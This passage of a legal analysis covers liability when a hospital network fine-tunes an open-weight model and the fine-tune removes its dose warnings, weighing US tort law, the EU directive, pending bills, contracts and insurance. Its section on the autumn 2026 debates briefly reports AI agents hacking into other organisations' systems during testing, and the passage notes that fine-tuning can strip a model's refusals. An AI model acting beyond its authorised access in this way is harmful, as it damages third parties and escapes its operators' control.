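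UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes that a system that keeps learning after release has no fixed design for a court to judge. Fine-tuned weights are easier to judge because they don't change between releases, but a court can examine the version that hurt the patient only if somebody kept a copy.

Even if the model is a product, the hospital may not count as its seller. Most American courts treat hospitals as service providers, so patients usually have to prove negligence. A mother sued Quest Diagnostics and its subsidiary Athena, alleging that Athena had misclassified a genetic mutation in her son, who died. In 2018 South Carolina's highest court held that a laboratory running a genetic test at a doctor's request acts as a health care provider, which brought the case under the state's special rules for medical claims. The choice between product and service, which decided the FDA's powers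 over LDTs, can therefore also decide what an injured person has to prove and how long they have to sue.

### Parts, alterations and warnings

The original developer will probably argue that it supplied only a component. Under the component-parts rule, a company that sells a sound part is not usually liable when someone else builds that part into a dangerous product. The company is liable if the part was defective, or if it was substantially involved in building the part into the product and this made the product defective.

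A developer that posted sound weights online and had never heard of the hospital network would have a strong defence under this rule. The defence would be much weaker if the developer had run the fine-tuning for the network or sent engineers to help. The judge in *Garcia* allowed a claim against Google as a component supplier because the mother alleged that Google had helped build its technology into the chatbot app.

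The developer's other main defence is that someone substantially modified its product. In 1980 New York's highest court decided a case about a plastic-moulding machine whose owner had cut a hole in the safety gate to speed up production. A worker reached through the hole and was hurt. The court held that the maker was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew about the practice. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), an employer had removed the guard from a meat grinder. The same court held that a maker may still have to warn about the danger of a modification it can foresee.

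Those two cases suggest a sensible division of responsibility for open-weight models. The developer would have to warn modifiers that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals, but it would not have to make them impossible to remove. Many other states give more weight to whether the maker could foresee the alteration. That rule helps the patient, because a developer that invites people to fine-tune its model can hardly claim that it could not foresee fine-tuning.

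Courts also normally require the maker of a prescription drug to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks and explain them. An AI developer might similarly argue that warning the hospital network was enough. But a warning about fine-tuning is useful mainly to the engineers who alter the model, and the clinician who approves a draft may never see it. If the network receives the warning and keeps it in the engineering department, the developer has a much stronger defence than the network.

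### Europe's new product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, and businesses can't claim under it.

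Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer under the directive. A European hospital network therefore could not avoid liability by arguing, as the American laboratories did, that it had never sold anything. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the older 1985 directive in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital had made a fluid for flushing donated kidneys, and a defect in it ruined a kidney meant for a transplant. The court held that the hospital authority could be liable even though it made the fluid for its own patients, who paid nothing.

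Component manufacturers are also liable. If a defect in the original model made the network's system defective, the patient could claim the full amount from either the developer or the network. Whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other. The developer would not be liable if it showed that the defect came from the network's design of its system.

Someone who substantially modifies another company's product, outside that company's control, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Whether a change is substantial depends first on the safety rules for that kind of product. Where those rules set no threshold, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the maker did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and must also create or increase a hazard. This test does not depend on compute, so a small fine-tune that removed dose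 warnings could make the network liable as a manufacturer, even though it used 50,000 times too little compute to make the network the model's provider under the European Commission's guidelines.

The modifier has a defence if the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the modifier would have to show by testing that the original model made the same mistake.

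The rules on evidence may help patients most. Once a patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, so an organisation that kept its test results has a considerable advantage.

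The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A student who posts altered weights as a hobby would normally be exempt. A hospital that built the student's model into its own product could be liable for a defect in the model, and could not pass the claim on to the student under the directive. It is less certain whether a large company that gives its weights away is exempt, because it charges nothing for them but may release them to attract customers for its paid services.

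Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's justice ministry published a draft in September 2025 that would replace the country's 1989 product liability act. A directive does not by itself allow one private party to sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, patients will have to rely on the older law. Judges there must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

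The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation, including in cases such as discrimination that product liability does not cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, have since pointed to gaps in the law, and that there are renewed calls for legislation. The members were responding to cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems during testing. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, maintains that the AI Act is enough.

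### The American argument in autumn 2026

The same incidents started a dispute over liability in Washington. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, believe existing liability law would work better than new rules. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Bessent refused to give AI companies a "liability shield" and held OpenAI's management responsible for one attack. But Eastland also reports that there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or how to divide the cost between a developer and the organisation that uses its system.

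Existing criminal law is poorly suited to the incidents. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that federal hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and no employee had told the agents to break in. One lawyer Johnson interviewed thought a company could not claim ignorance after the second or third incident. Civil courts could treat modifiers similarly. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes and finds that this removes dose warnings may be unlucky if it is the first, but it is probably careless if the fault is already widely known.

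Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would change the hacking law. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that an operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Modifiers could belong to either category. A security firm that fine-tuned an open-weight model and ran it would be an operator. If it had also removed the model's refusals, it would be the party best able to restore them, which is a good reason to hold it to the developer's standard too.

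Other proposals went further. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). A week later Rep. Lori Trahan published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and are preparing further bills on liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

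Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that a separate group of senators discussed giving developers a legal duty of care and letting the commerce secretary ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress would need to word that provision carefully, because tort law is mostly state law and a broad clause might cancel the claims the administration wants to rely on.

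The recent rulings and most of the proposals concern AI companies' own systems. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses two cases. In June 2026, a German court decided that Google is liable for false statements in its AI search summaries, and in an earlier Canadian case, Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had promised. Neither case involved a model that someone had modified without the developer's involvement, but they suggest that the hospital network could not blame its software or tell patients that they should have checked the advice themselves.

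### How the bills treat a fine-tune

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Hawley introduced with the Democrat Richard Durbin in 2025, is one of the few American proposals with detailed rules on modification. The bill, which has not become law, would let injured people sue AI developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product or an unreasonably dangerous defect. Hooper Lundy's *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill* (2025) notes that it would cover AI systems in health care.

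Under this bill, a deployer that makes a "substantial modification" is liable as a developer. The change must be deliberate, it must alter the product's purpose, function, design or use, and the developer must not have authorised or reasonably anticipated it. If the original developer had encouraged hospitals to fine-tune its model, the network's change would probably not qualify. However, the bill also counts fine-tuning as part of a product's "design" and defines a developer as anyone who designs a product, even for their own use. A court could therefore still hold the network liable. The drafters should specify which result they want.

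The original developer would avoid strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. Under another provision, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed. This could be expensive for hospitals that use foreign open-weight models, since it covers defects that were in the model before the hospital downloaded it.

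The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures written by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, would leave even more responsibility with original developers. A third party becomes the manufacturer only if the developer proves that the third party changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning never counts, and neither does any modification that the developer should have known its release would enable. Developers of open-weight models could therefore rarely use this defence.

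Under the model bill, the network would be jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and the network's own conduct helped cause the injury, so the patient could collect the whole sum from it. The bill also requires developers to keep test records for six years and lets a court draw conclusions against a developer that can't produce them. It doesn't require this of organisations that merely deploy a model, which seems a mistake because only the network would have the records of its own fine-tuning.

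The RISE Act takes the opposite approach. According to PYMNTS, it would keep doctors and other professionals responsible for checking an AI tool's output and require developers to publish the model's specifications. The bill, as published on Congress.wiki, would block state-law claims against a qualifying developer over errors that arise when a professional uses its product, with exceptions such as fraud. In the worked example, a clinician approved the draft, so the hospital and the clinician might have to pay even if the mistake came from the original model. Published specifications would help them choose a model but would not reveal every fault.

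### Contracts and insurance

A contract between the developer and the network cannot normally take away the patient's right to sue, because the patient never signed it. But it can determine who ultimately pays, and the standard terms favour developers. Meta's licence for Llama 4 supplies the model without warranties and requires users to indemnify Meta (cover its losses) if a third party sues over their use of the model. The open-source licence for OpenAI's gpt-oss models also disclaims warranties and most liability, but does not require users to indemnify OpenAI.

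Paid services give customers somewhat more protection, though not much for this kind of harm. In its business terms of late 2023, OpenAI promised to indemnify customers against claims that its services infringed someone's intellectual property. The promise did not cover injuries, or claims arising from the customer's fine-tuning or training data. The terms also limited OpenAI's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that had paid $100,000 in that time and then owed a patient $2 million could recover at most $100,000 under such terms.

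A hospital could try to negotiate with the developer for notice of updates, access to old versions, co-operation in an investigation and an indemnity for faults already in the original model. A large hospital network might get these terms, but a small clinic probably would not, and nobody can negotiate with the developer of a model they simply downloaded. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or repair the model. The institute's model legislation would void clauses that make others indemnify a developer. The AI LEAD Act would bar developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

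Insurance may not fill the gap. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies. A hospital's separate malpractice policy might still cover a clinician who approved a bad draft, but the hospital should check whether that policy also covers software the hospital altered.

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that pays for certain claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did at first. To use such a policy, a hospital has to know how well its model performed when it was new. The before-and-after tests would provide that figure, and insurers could reasonably charge more to hospitals that hadn't run them.

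### Three versions of the hospital case

Suppose the patient in the worked example has losses of $2 million. The hospital network would probably owe the patient something in every version of the case, because it is responsible for its employees and chose to rely on the model. The cause of the missing warning would determine how much of the $2 million the network could recover from the developer.

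| What went wrong | Who would probably bear most of the cost | Evidence that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The original model already omitted the warning | The developer if it promoted the model for medical use, otherwise the network | Both versions' answers to the patient's notes; the developer's tests and advertising |
| Fine-tuning removed the warning | The network | Both versions' answers; the network's test records; any warning from the developer |
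| The developer updated the model without notice | The developer, unless the contract limits what it owes | Dated version logs; the network's tests before and after the update |

If the original model was at fault, rerunning the patient's notes on it should produce the same omission. The patient or the network could then argue that the developer's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. A developer that had advertised the model to hospitals would struggle to rebut this, but one that had clearly warned against medical use could say that the network built a medical system from a model the developer had not offered for that purpose. Under the European directive, the patient could claim from both the developer and the network.

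The second version is the worked example as it actually happened. The network would probably pay most of the $2 million because it never repeated the developer's tests. It could ask the developer for a share if the developer knew that training on clinical notes tends to remove warnings and didn't disclose it. The network would have a better chance of getting that share if it had used the developer's paid service, because the developer could then have tested the altered model.

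A single rerun may prove little, since models can answer the same question differently each time. An expert could run the notes through each version 100 times. Suppose the original omits the warning 4 times and the altered model 60 times. If fine-tuning only adds failures, it caused about 56 of the 60 omissions, or 93 per cent. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 93 per cent would be more than enough.

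General test results are weaker evidence. Suppose nobody kept the patient's notes, and the parties know only that the original model fails on 1 per cent of similar cases and the altered model on 3 per cent. The chance that fine-tuning caused this particular omission is then (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or about 67 per cent. If the altered model's rate were 1.8 per cent, the chance would fall to 44 per cent, and a claim based on these figures alone would fail. In general, the failure rate has to more than double for such a claim to succeed. Some American courts use the same reasoning when people claim that a chemical gave them cancer.

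In the third version, the network uses the paid service and its tuned model passes every test in March. In May the developer moves the model to a newer base version without telling anyone, and the patient is hurt in June. The network has a strong claim if the contract promised notice or a fixed version. In Europe the developer could not argue that its product was safe when first supplied, because under the directive manufacturers are liable for updates within their control. But if the network had stopped running its daily checks, a court might award it less, since those checks could have caught the change within a day. The network would also need to prove when the update happened, and without its own version logs it would depend on the developer's.

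The patient may not care how the court divides the blame, as long as someone can pay. Suppose a court awards $2 million and assigns 70 per cent of the blame to the network and 30 per cent to a foreign developer that ignores the judgment. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $2 million from the network. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the patient gets $1.4 million.

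### Whether liability would be enough

There is a good case for leaving the whole question to liability. A court can look at what a modifier did and what it should have known, without a compute threshold or a definition of significant change. Those who make harmless modifications bear no burden beyond the care they choose to take. Ohm praised the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case, for being able to apply old principles to new situations. Liability also compensates injured people, which a fine paid to a regulator does not.

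But liability influences only organisations that expect to be caught. Suppose a $22,000 set of tests has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a $2 million injury. The tests are clearly worthwhile, since they prevent $200,000 of harm on average. If only one such injury in twenty leads to a payment, however, testing saves the hospital just $10,000 on average, which is less than the tests cost. Patients with failing kidneys are already ill, so a family may well blame a bad outcome on the disease.

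The history of LDTs supports this worry. Patients could sue laboratories during the decades when the FDA left them alone, yet some laboratories still sold tests for a virus that had nothing to do with the patient's illness. Lawsuits may have deterred other bad tests, but they evidently did not keep all of them off the market.

Liability is weakest when the modifier is anonymous and cannot be found, or when a disaster costs more than the responsible company owns. Strict liability and compulsory insurance would help with some large losses, but not when the modifier has no money or insurance. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could clarify how tort law applies to modifiers, but warn that such clarification and voluntary guidance may not be enough.

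Courts would reach better decisions if the law required modifiers to record which base model they used, what data they trained it on, what their tests found and when each version went into use. Modifiers who hold the altered weights should also keep a copy, because an expert cannot run a patient's notes on a deleted model. For the same reason, the developers of paid services should keep old versions for as long as patients can sue.
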